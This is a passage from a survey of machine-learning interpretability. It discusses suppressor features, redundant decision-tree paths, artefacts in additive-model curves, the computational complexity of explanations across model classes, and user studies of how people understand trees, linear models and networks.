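In the simpler example, let s = 1 and d = 3, so that x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and let every average be zero. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, weight times difference from the average, gives x₁ a share of +4 and x₂ a share of −3. The smallest change, in straight-line distance, that brings the output down to 0 lowers x₁ by a half and raises x₂ by a half. A person who followed this counterfactual explanation would therefore change x₂, which has nothing to do with the outcome.

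A few methods do give the suppressor zero importance, and all of them use the training data as well as the model. One is the *Pattern* method, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example the output is s, which does not vary with d, so the importance of x₂ is zero. But using the data is not always enough. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features still gave the suppressor some importance.

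Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors undermine most uses of explanations. An expert who checks whether the highlighted features make medical sense may reject a good model. A weight on sex or race in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it corrects another feature for the attribute's irrelevant influence, and the weight alone doesn't show which. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how the features and the outcome are related in the data. In their view, linear and additive models share this limitation with post hoc methods, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is misleading.

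One can reply that the weight of −1 correctly describes the model. If a clerk enters x₂ as 4 instead of 3, the output falls from 1 to 0, and the person concerned needs to know how much x₂ affects the output. The weight is misleading only as a description of the world, where x₁ and x₂ rise together if the disturbance grows, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues accept that some people need only the description of the model, such as a developer who wants to find out which features the model doesn't need. But they question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature when its output is statistically independent of that feature, as it is here.

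Both sides are right about different questions. An applicant who wants to contest an entry in a file needs the weights that the lender applied, and a linear model shows them directly. But the weights are not enough to find out what makes people repay, or what an applicant should change in life and not just on the form. A neural network has no advantage here, because it can subtract a disturbance just as a linear model does, and the reader would not find a −1 in its formula.

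### Redundant tests on a tree's path

A path through a decision tree lists facts about one case and does not rank the features. Those facts are always enough to fix the output, but some may be unnecessary. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, compare paths with minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts that guarantee the output and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

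Their main example is the function

(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄).

A second lender approves applicants who have either a job and a clean payment record, or a guarantor and a deposit. Its decision tree checks for a job first. An applicant with a job, a poor record, a guarantor and a deposit follows the path x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 to approval. The path includes four facts, but the guarantor and the deposit are enough for approval. Someone who took the path as the explanation might think the job had helped, or that the poor record had counted in the applicant's favour.

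Removing any of the tree's tests would change some decisions, so the tree is not badly built. But there are two separate ways to qualify, and a tree has to finish testing for one before it tests for the other. For n features in n/2 pairs, the tree has a path with n tests where two facts would be enough, so the gap widens as pairs are added.

The first lender's tree has the same defect. The refused applicant had a clean record and a home, but no steady income and a young account. The tree tests income, then missed payments, then the age of the account, so the path includes the clean record among the grounds for refusal, although the lack of steady income and the young account are enough for refusal. Testing the age of the account before the payment record would shorten this applicant's path, but would give a redundant test to an applicant with an old account and missed payments. In the original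 order, five of the seven paths contain at least one redundant test, and half of the sixteen possible applicants follow one of those five.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that for some functions every decision tree contains redundancy. Take a rule that approves anyone who has at least one of m features. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "yes" leads straight to approval, and a "no" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. One path therefore consists of m − 1 negative answers followed by a positive one, which alone guarantees approval. This happens whatever the order of the tests, so even the smallest possible tree has such a path. Izza et al. also prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if each of its paths is a minimal sufficient reason, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce such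 a tree.

The two papers report measurements on trees from several training tools. One tool, IAI, comes from the company Interpretable AI and is meant to produce interpretable trees. The experiments limited its trees to a depth of six, while an older tool, ITI, grew deeper ones.

| Trees | Paths with a redundant test | Share of possible inputs on those paths |
|---|---|---|
| IAI, average over datasets | 32.1% | 20.1% |
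| ITI, average over datasets | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| IAI, a lending dataset | 73% | 80% |
| ITI, the same lending dataset | 69% | 80% |
| CART, Monk 2 | 62% | 22% |
| GOSDT, Monk 2 | 55% | 48% |

The last two rows show the two trees, with 16 and 9 leaves, that Rudin and colleagues compared for the Monk 2 dataset. The smaller tree is more accurate and has a slightly lower share of redundant paths, but those paths cover more than twice as many of the possible inputs. So making a tree as small as possible does not remove the problem. All 24 published example trees that Izza and colleagues list, most of them from textbooks and surveys, also have at least one redundant path. Some trees in the experiments had none, including IAI's tree for recognising handwritten digits.

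In deep trees the excess can be very large. One path in a tree for a thyroid dataset was 40 tests long, while its minimal explanations involved five or six features. (ITI's trees often test the same feature more than once on a path.)

*How to remove it.* A computer can strip out the redundant facts quickly. The method takes one feature on the path at a time and lets it have any value. It then searches the tree for a leaf with a different output that the case could now reach. If there is none, the feature is redundant and stays free. Otherwise the method restores its value and goes on to the next one. For the applicant with the guarantor, freeing x₄ opens the way to a refusal, and so does freeing x₃, so both facts stay. Freeing x₂ and then x₁ opens no such way, because every refusal in the tree requires the applicant to lack a guarantor or a deposit. In the experiments, removing the redundancy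 took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, whereas IAI needed 70 seconds on average to train a tree. (Finding the smallest explanation of all, and not merely one from which nothing can be dropped, is a harder problem.)

The shortened explanation may not be the only one. One ten-test path in the experiments had 39 different minimal explanations, each with two to four features. A path can also leave out other reasons for the same decision. If an applicant to the second lender has all four features, the tree approves the loan after testing for the job and the payment record. The guarantor and the deposit would also have been enough, but they are not on the path.

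Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Shallow trees remain simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person can follow a six-test path from start to finish even if some of the tests are redundant. One or two unnecessary facts in a list of six are a small burden for most readers, but they matter more when the reader will act on the list. A doctor might attend to a symptom that made no difference, and a refused applicant might try to fix something that was never a problem. The measurements therefore show that printing the path is a poor way to give reasons, not that trees are opaque. The structure of trees also allows the unnecessary tests to be removed quickly, which counts in their favour.

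### The curves of an additive model

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, describe additive models in which the heights of the curves add up to the prediction on a converted scale. In a yes-or-no problem that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds, so a rise of 0.7 in the age curve roughly doubles the odds. To work out a prediction by hand, a reader finds the person's value on the horizontal axis of each graph, reads off the height of the curve, and adds up the heights.

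The shapes the curves can take depend on the training method. *Splines* produce smooth curves. An *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, builds each curve from many small decision trees that each use a single feature, so the curve can jump suddenly. FLAM penalises differences between neighbouring values, which tends to produce flat stretches. Logistic regression allows only straight lines.

The best-known case for such models is the asthma and pneumonia example that Lipton cites, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes more fully. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data had linked asthma to a lower risk of death,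 which was misleading because the lower risk came from the intensive care that these patients usually received. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same link, and perhaps other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, with some extra terms for pairs of features, on the pneumonia data. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it too gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This time anyone could see the term responsible, and the developers could remove or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

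The case is good evidence that readable models help people find mistakes, but finding this one depended on readers who knew how hospitals treat asthma. The curve looks the same whether a condition protects patients or merely gets them better care, and a wrong but medically plausible pattern might have gone unnoticed. Removing a term also doesn't fully remove the pattern if correlated features, such as a patient's medication, carry part of it.

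Chang and colleagues found further oddities of this kind in intensive care records. One feature measured how well patients' lungs passed oxygen into the blood, and the EBM's curve for it showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at 332. Doctors usually do not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflected healthier patients who had not been measured. The EBM's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors intervene when blood pressure reaches these round numbers.

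### Equally accurate models with different curves

Not every additive model showed these artefacts. FLAM also found the drop at 332, but the spline could not bend sharply enough, which distorted its curve between 300 and 600 and made it underestimate the risk for patients in that range. Only the tree-based methods picked up the dips in the curve for blood pressure. Yet the EBM, the spline and FLAM were the three most accurate additive models on this dataset, so a developer who compared only their scores would have had little reason to suspect that their curves differed.

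The differences matter more when the feature is race. Chang and colleagues trained additive models on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. Three of the models had similar accuracy, but race clearly changed the predicted risk in the spline model and FLAM and had almost no effect in a variant of the EBM. The predicted risk also rose steeply with the defendant's length of stay in the spline model, while length of stay had no effect in FLAM.

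Part of the explanation is how training divides credit between correlated features. The standard EBM takes the features in turn and lets each account for some of the remaining error. The variant, EBM-BF, always picks the feature that most reduces the error at that step. A strong feature can then absorb what a weaker, correlated one would have contributed, and the weaker feature's curve stays flat. Chang and colleagues give the example of a model that appears not to use race because it has picked up the racial pattern through postcodes. A flat curve for race therefore doesn't prove that the predictions are free of racial bias. Models with few active features, which developers often prefer because they are easier to read, can conceal more bias of this kind.

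They can also make worse predictions for small groups. On a census dataset of 32,561 people, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, EBM-BF's prediction loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". On COMPAS, its loss was only 0.5% higher overall, but 6% higher for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, though, and EBM-BF did slightly better than the standard EBM for the 11 Native American defendants, so the COMPAS numbers are weak evidence by themselves.

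Chang and colleagues recommend additive models based on trees, and the standard EBM in particular, because they spread their predictions over many features and reproduced known patterns in the data more faithfully. This is reasonable advice for someone exploring a dataset, but it doesn't settle which curve for race is right, and they say there is no easy way to judge which of the two EBMs is causally correct. Error bars would not settle it either. Training the same algorithm repeatedly on different parts of the data gives a band around the average curve, but the band measures only how much that algorithm's curve varies, and two algorithms can each have a narrow band around a different curve.

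A *Rashomon set* is a group of models of one class that predict about equally well on the same data, and these additive models nearly belong to one. Each gives an exact account of its own predictions. A court that used EBM-BF could truthfully tell a defendant that race had added almost nothing to the score. If it had used the spline, which was nearly as accurate, it would have had to tell the same defendant that race had made a considerable difference.

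## How hard it is to compute an explanation for each class of model

A model's class can determine how hard an explanation is to compute, though not whether a person can understand the model. Barceló and colleagues compared the difficulty of computing explanations for decision trees, linear models and neural networks, and later papers extended the comparison to ensembles and additive models.

### Easy and hard problems

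Complexity theory studies how the worst-case number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the input. For a question about a model's decision, the input is the model and the case to explain. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. Checking every possible applicant takes longer than polynomial time, because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible applicants.

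A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether an applicant could get the loan by changing at most three features. Running the model once checks a proposed set of changes, but finding the right changes may take far longer. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. The class coNP is defined the same way, except that the short proof is for a "no".

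For some problems, even checking a suggested answer is hard. One example is deciding whether any three facts about a refused loan applicant guarantee the refusal when the model is a neural network. To check three suggested facts, a computer would have to establish that no possible applicant who shares them gets the loan. Such problems belong to the *second level* of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as how many of the applicants who share the three facts get the loan. Researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in #P are harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ.

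If P equalled NP, every problem in NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would have a polynomial-time method, and most of the differences between models in this section would disappear. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central problem and a traditional "warmup" for P ≠ NP. Five days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated a solution of P versus NP itself as hypothetical.

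### Four questions about one refusal

Barceló and colleagues compare classes one question at a time. For a question Q, a class of models C₁ is strictly more interpretable than a class C₂ if

Q for C₁ is in K₁, Q for C₂ is hard for K₂, and K₁ ⊊ K₂.

Here K₁ and K₂ are complexity classes, "hard for K₂" means at least as hard as every problem in K₂, and the last condition means that K₂ contains every problem in K₁ and some others. The definition still works even though every linear classifier is also a neural network, because it compares whole classes of models, and explanations can be easier to compute for part of a class than for all of it.

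The four questions all apply to the imaginary lender's rule, 3a + 2b + 2c + 1d ≥ 4, and to the applicant who scored 3, with a clean payment record and a home but no steady income or old account.

The smallest change that would reverse the decision is to one feature, either the income or the age of the account. The smallest sufficient reason for the decision is the pair a = 0 and c = 0. We can also check whether a proposed set of facts is a sufficient reason. The pair a = 0 and b = 1 is not, because an old account would bring this applicant's score to 5. Finally, we can count how many of the possible applicants who share certain facts get the loan. Of the eight with a = 0, the lender approves two.

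Listing the sixteen possible applicants is enough to answer all this, but for larger models a computer needs a method that uses the model's structure.

### Why a ranking is enough for a linear model

A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so changing a feature would move the score by a fixed amount. For the refused applicant, gaining a steady income would add 3 points and having an older account would add 2. Giving up the home would subtract 1, and a missed payment would subtract 2. The features, ranked by how much changing them would help, are income, account age, home ownership and payment record.

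To find the smallest change, the computer changes features from the top of the ranking until the decision flips. Here, changing the income is enough. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it fixes features from the top until no change to the rest could raise the score to 4. With only the income fixed, an older account could still bring the score to 5. Once the account's age is fixed too, any change to the other two features would lower the score, so the refusal is certain.

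This procedure cannot miss a smaller reason. The highest score the model can still reach is the current score plus the possible gains of all the free features. Suppose a sufficient reason includes a feature with a small possible gain and leaves out one with a larger gain. Swapping the two leaves less to gain, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating such swaps shows that if any set of k features is sufficient, so are the k features with the largest possible gains. The computer therefore only has to sort the features by possible gain and check the top one, the top two and so on.

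Trees do not allow this shortcut, because the value of fixing one feature can depend on which others are fixed. For example, a lender might approve anyone who has either a job and a clean record or a guarantor and a deposit. For an applicant with all four, every feature is equally important, but the job and the clean record together guarantee approval, while the job and the guarantor do not. An algorithm therefore has to consider combinations of features, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees. Removing redundant tests from a path quickly gives a sufficient reason, but a completely different set of features might be smaller.

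### Trees, linear models and networks compared

Trees are better for counting. Each leaf covers a separate block of applicants, and the tests on its path determine how many there are. In the first lender's tree, applicants without a steady income can reach only one approving leaf. It requires a clean record and an old account but doesn't test home ownership, so it covers two applicants. The computer can also use the leaves to find the smallest change that would get an applicant approved. For each approving leaf, it counts the tests on the path that the applicant would fail, and then takes the lowest count.

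For linear models, exact counting is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues show this using the counting version of the knapsack problem, which asks how many selections of items stay within a weight limit. But the difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a table of how many applicants reach each total. Among applicants without a steady income, the totals from 0 to 5 occur 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, and the two applicants with totals of 4 and 5 are approved. A scorecard with a hundred yes-or-no features worth up to 10 points each has at most 1,001 totals, against about 10³⁰ possible applicants. Even when the weights have many digits, a polynomial-time method can approximate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, neural networks allow neither a polynomial-time exact count when weights are small nor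 a polynomial-time approximation.

Explanations of neural networks are hard to compute because a network can represent any logical formula compactly. When a and b are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and similar units compute "or" and "not". Checking whether a network ever approves anyone may therefore require checking whether a logical formula has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

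| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting approvals | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The table largely supports the popular ranking. All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks. Three are easier for linear models than for networks, and exact counting is equally hard for both. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

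It is less informative about depth, because the results already hold for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer scale of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result requires another unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, and it falls well short of showing that every extra layer makes a network harder to explain.

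Even a change that is close to the smallest can be hard for a lender with a neural network to find. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, find that such explanations are often hard to compute and prove that, under certain assumptions, they are also hard to approximate. They discuss what this means for policymakers who want to regulate explanations.

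### Explaining the whole model

An auditor may care less about one applicant than about which features can affect anyone's decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a *global sufficient reason* as a set of features that determines the output whatever values those features take. For the first lender, the only such set contains all four features, because even home ownership, worth one point, decides the outcome for someone who has a steady income and nothing else.

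Now suppose the lender raises the weight on steady income from 3 to 4. Home ownership still earns a point, but it never affects a decision again. It could matter only to someone with exactly 3 points from the other features, and the weights 4, 2 and 2 cannot add up to 3. A reader of the formula could easily overlook this. To detect it in general, a computer has to find out whether some selection of weights adds up to a number just below the threshold, a version of the subset-sum problem. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest global sufficient reason of a linear model is coNP-complete, whereas the local version takes polynomial time. (For scorecards with small whole-number weights, the table of totals solves this problem too.)

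For trees and networks, by contrast, the smallest sufficient reason is easier to compute globally than locally. For trees, the local problem is NP-complete, but the global one takes polynomial time because the computer can compare pairs of leaves with different outputs. For networks, the difficulty falls from Σ₂ᵖ-complete locally to coNP-complete globally. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which contains exactly the features that affect the output for at least one input. The computer can therefore test features one at a time instead of searching through combinations.

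The pattern depends on the question. A feature is *necessary* for a decision if every sufficient reason for that decision includes it. This is easy to test for a single decision of a network by changing the feature and rerunning the network to see whether the output changes. Testing whether a feature is necessary for all of a network's decisions is coNP-complete.

The global results also weaken the case for linear models. Finding the smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete for both linear models and networks, so by this measure the intermediate layers make no difference. The lender's inequality describes the whole model in a form a person can understand, unlike a list of a network's weights, but some facts about the whole model are hard to compute even from such an inequality.

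### Combining simple models

In their 2025 paper on ensembles, Bassan and colleagues show that linear models lose their advantage when as few as two are combined. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who pass two linear rules with the same weights, one requiring at least 1,000 points and the other at most 1,000. It is easy to tell whether anyone can pass either rule alone. But to tell whether anyone can pass both, a computer must look for features worth exactly 1,000 points, which is the subset-sum problem again. With two linear models, finding the smallest change is NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for a neural network.

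Explanations remain manageable to compute for an ensemble of a few trees. A computer can check every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, which for k trees with m leaves each gives at most mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 20 leaves each give up to 8,000. For any fixed number of trees, polynomial methods can therefore find the smallest change, check a reason, count and compute Shapley values. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is NP-hard even for one tree. A hundred trees with 20 leaves each would give up to 20¹⁰⁰ combinations, and Bassan and colleagues prove that large ensembles stay hard to explain even if the size of each tree has a fixed limit.

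They conclude that a developer who wants explanations to be computable should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. But a person trying to read the trees might well prefer the shallow ones, at least when reading them one at a time.

Ensembles of neural networks are no harder than single networks on this scale, because a computer can quickly merge them into one larger network.

### Curves, and features that interact

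Additive models also add up separate contributions, so the ranking method should work for them, with an extra step to find each curve's highest or lowest point and so how far it could move the score. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that the difficulty of this step depends on the type of curve and the values a feature can take. If each feature has a short list of possible values, a computer can try them all. If the curve is a spline, a computer can calculate the extremes directly. But if the feature varies continuously or over a huge range, and the curve is a neural network or an ensemble of boosted trees, finding the extremes is intractable in the worst case. Checking a reason is then coNP-complete, and finding the smallest change is NP-complete.

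Developers of additive models often sort each feature's values into a small number of bins anyway, which puts the model in the easy case.

Checking whether a feature affects any decision is easier when features vary continuously. With spline curves, such a feature affects some decision unless its curve contributes nothing anywhere, which a computer can check quickly. With yes-or-no features, the question is coNP-complete because the possible totals can jump over the threshold, as they did after the lender changed the weight on income.

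Explaining a decision can also be harder than explaining the score behind it. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee's formula quickly gives each feature's share of the score by multiplying the feature's weight by its distance from the average. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing exact Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision is #P-complete, even for additive models with simple curves, because the output is no longer additive once a threshold is applied. Small whole-number weights make this computation easier too. A lender can therefore quickly calculate how much each feature lowered an applicant's score, but may be unable to calculate exactly how much each contributed to the refusal.

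These are worst cases, and explanations can be manageable to compute in practice even when a model's curves are neural networks. A *neural additive model* has one small network for each feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest sufficient reason in such a model. It uses a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about all the inputs in a given range. The verifier computes a range for the lowest point of each curve (or the highest, depending on the decision) and narrows these ranges until they no longer overlap. This ranks the features, and a binary search then finds how many from the top are enough. The guarantee usually covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so it is weaker than one that covers every possible applicant.

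Purely additive models leave out *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Developers often add some back to gain accuracy, as Caruana and colleagues did with pairs of features in their pneumonia model. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) that this can remove the advantage completely. For neural additive models whose components each depend on at most some fixed number of features, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general. That number may be larger than two, so the result may not cover models that add only pairs.

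They also find two ways to recover an efficient method. One is to use a stricter definition of a sufficient reason. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are fixed, x₂ is free, and the model adds a component that depends on x₁ and x₂ to another that depends on x₂ and x₃. With x₂ = 0 the components contribute −2 and 3, and with x₂ = 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so fixing x₁ and x₃ guarantees a positive output. A *strongly sufficient* reason must guarantee the output even if x₂ can take a different value in each component. The total could then be −2 − 2 = −4, so fixing x₁ and x₃ is not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient reason is also a sufficient reason, though perhaps a larger one than necessary. The stricter definition lets the computer analyse the components separately.

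The other way applies when interactions are sparse. The method merges components that share features into groups, so that no feature belongs to two groups. If every group is small, the method can treat each one much like a single feature in an additive model and find the smallest sufficient reason in the ordinary sense.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, using models with pairwise interactions, and compared them with two procedures that remove one feature at a time. In the sparse case, their reasons were smaller on average for all nine datasets. On German Credit, a set of loan records, their reasons contained 31% of the features, against 66% and 55% for the other procedures, and took about three and a half minutes to compute, against 51 and 27 minutes. On HELOC, which describes applicants for home equity credit, they contained 21% of the features, against 55% and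 62%. With strong sufficiency, their reasons were smaller than those from both alternatives on only four datasets.

These are large improvements on hard problems, but the HELOC explanations still took about twelve minutes each, and their guarantee covered only inputs close to the applicant's data. For a linear scorecard, a computer can find the smallest reason almost instantly by sorting the features, and the guarantee covers every possible applicant.

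### Looser reasons and realistic applicants

A sufficient reason must hold without exception, which can make it long. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, say this strictness is commonly criticized, and they study reasons that only have to hold with a chosen probability. If every combination of features is equally likely, the lack of a steady income is enough for refusal in six of eight cases, so it is a sufficient reason by itself for anyone who accepts 75% certainty.

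The relaxation can make explanations harder to find. If the lender adds the true fact that the applicant has missed no payments, the probability of refusal falls to 50%, because an old account would now be enough for the loan. Adding a fact can therefore invalidate a probable sufficient reason, which never happens with a strict one. As a result, removing facts one by one no longer reliably reaches a minimal set, and finding such a set is NP-hard even for a decision tree. Bassan and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears in the global version, which averages the probability over all inputs. A minimal set for a tree can then be found in polynomial time.

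Another complaint about strict reasons is that they must hold even for applicants who could not exist. If nobody without a steady income had an account older than five years, the missing income alone would determine the decision for every real applicant, but the strict definition would still require the reason to include the account's age. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) lets explanations ignore unrealistic inputs. Recognising those inputs requires a second model, which can make the whole task hard and so remove a tree's advantage. In the paper's example, a tree distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Finding a minimal sufficient reason for its output takes polynomial time, but the task becomes NP-hard if a powerful model, such as a neural network, is used to determine which images are realistic.

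### What the measure leaves out

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for a typical model. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees in general, but a tree with 20 features has only 1,350 possible sets of one, two or three facts about an applicant, and a computer can quickly check them all. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study when limiting the size of the explanation, as in this example, or the size of parts of the model makes a hard problem tractable. Barceló and colleagues themselves call for analysis that focuses less on the worst case.

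They also concede that their ranking depends on the questions. The theory provides no way to decide whether the smallest sufficient reason matters more than the count of approvals, so it cannot establish whether trees or linear models are more interpretable overall. Ordyniak and colleagues draw the same lesson from several kinds of transparent model. For instance, some explanations are harder to compute for a *decision set*, an unordered collection of if-then rules, than for a tree, even though the decision set looks simpler. In their view, each kind of model supports different explanations that take different amounts of computation, so models can't simply be divided into interpretable and uninterpretable.

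The most serious objection is that the theory measures a computer's effort rather than a person's understanding. For a linear model with 5,000 features, the smallest sufficient reason might contain 2,000 of them. A computer would find it in a fraction of a second, but people would learn little from it. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they present their work as comparing a formal notion of interpretability with the folk wisdom about a subjective one.

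The amount of computation matters more directly if someone demands explanations with a guarantee. A lender with a linear model could easily attach the smallest sufficient reason to every refusal. A lender with a large neural network might have to offer an explanation that nobody has proved correct, or one that is longer than necessary. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the smallest explanation. However complicated the model is, the lender can use any approved applicant in its files as a counterfactual for a refused one, but the two people may differ in almost every feature.

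## Whether people understand simple models better

Researchers have also tested people's understanding of different models directly, by measuring whether participants follow a model's advice when they should, notice its mistakes, feel they understand it, and can work out its output. Simple models have a clear advantage only in working out the output, and even that depends on the model's size and how people see it.

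### Working out the output

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the popular ranking of model classes by interpretability in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. The models had two to five features. Because the data were synthetic, nobody could answer from general knowledge.

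Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a form that led them through the multiplications and additions, with one page for each layer of the network. After working out the output for one input, they had to say what it would be if one feature changed. This time they could see their earlier calculations but had no form for repeating them.

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
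|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone who guessed would have a 50% chance of getting each question right and a 25% chance of getting both right. The order of the three models matches the popular ranking, and Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable in this sense and networks are not. But participants did much worse with logistic regression than with the tree, and on the original input its advantage over the network was not statistically significant. More than a third of participants got the regression's output wrong even with a form that told them what to multiply and add.

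The network's poor result may also be due to its size. Every network in the study needed more operations than any of the regressions, so the effect of model class cannot be separated from the effect of size. Some participants spent over half an hour on a single network. People generally took longer when a model needed more operations, but accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The number of operations can vary a lot within one tree. In an example from the paper, one input takes 17 operations and another takes 32 because it reaches a deeper leaf.

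Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the class fixed and changed the display. They asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

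The other version added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, but gave nearly the same predictions. Some participants saw the model's weights, others saw only its output, and another group had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

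People who saw the two weights predicted the model's output best. Those who saw all eight did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The participants did not have to calculate exactly, and they could presumably have managed eight weights with a calculator and enough time. But a linear model with eight weights on familiar features is tiny by the standards of machine learning.

### What slows people down

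Developers often use a single number, such as the depth of a tree, to measure how hard a model is to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether different kinds of complexity affect readers in the same way. Participants used decision sets (if-then rules) to recommend meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody had relevant experience. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. They recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing a set of practice questions.

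New concepts slowed people down the most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, whereas each extra line added about one second. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This is surprising, since named parts might seem to make a complicated rule easier to follow. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

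None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants probably took longer instead of making more mistakes, and the practice questions had already removed many who could not do the task. The type of question did affect accuracy. Participants made more mistakes when asked whether a change in the input would alter the result than when asked to predict a recommendation.

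### Rules or weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that trees are generally easier to understand than linear models. In the study, 340 people predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The explanation they learned from was a small decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a mixture of the two. They could see it on some trials and had to rely on memory on others.

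For mushrooms, people who could see the tree while answering were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. For wine, people who worked from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). The weights also helped more for wine when participants had to change one attribute so that the network would give the other answer, although success rates were low, at 43.6% with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, this task showed no significant difference.

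Rawshan and colleagues think the tree suited the mushroom data because the relationships were less linear, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them, but those who had learned the tree did much worse from memory. Slack and colleagues' result for trees may therefore be partly due to their diagram, which participants could see throughout.

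The trees and weights in this study were approximations that agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown. A participant could follow the explanation perfectly and still get the network's answer wrong, especially when changing an attribute, because the approximation and the network switch answers at different points. The study is better evidence about rules and weights as forms of explanation than about trees and linear models that make the decisions themselves.

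### Following advice and noticing mistakes

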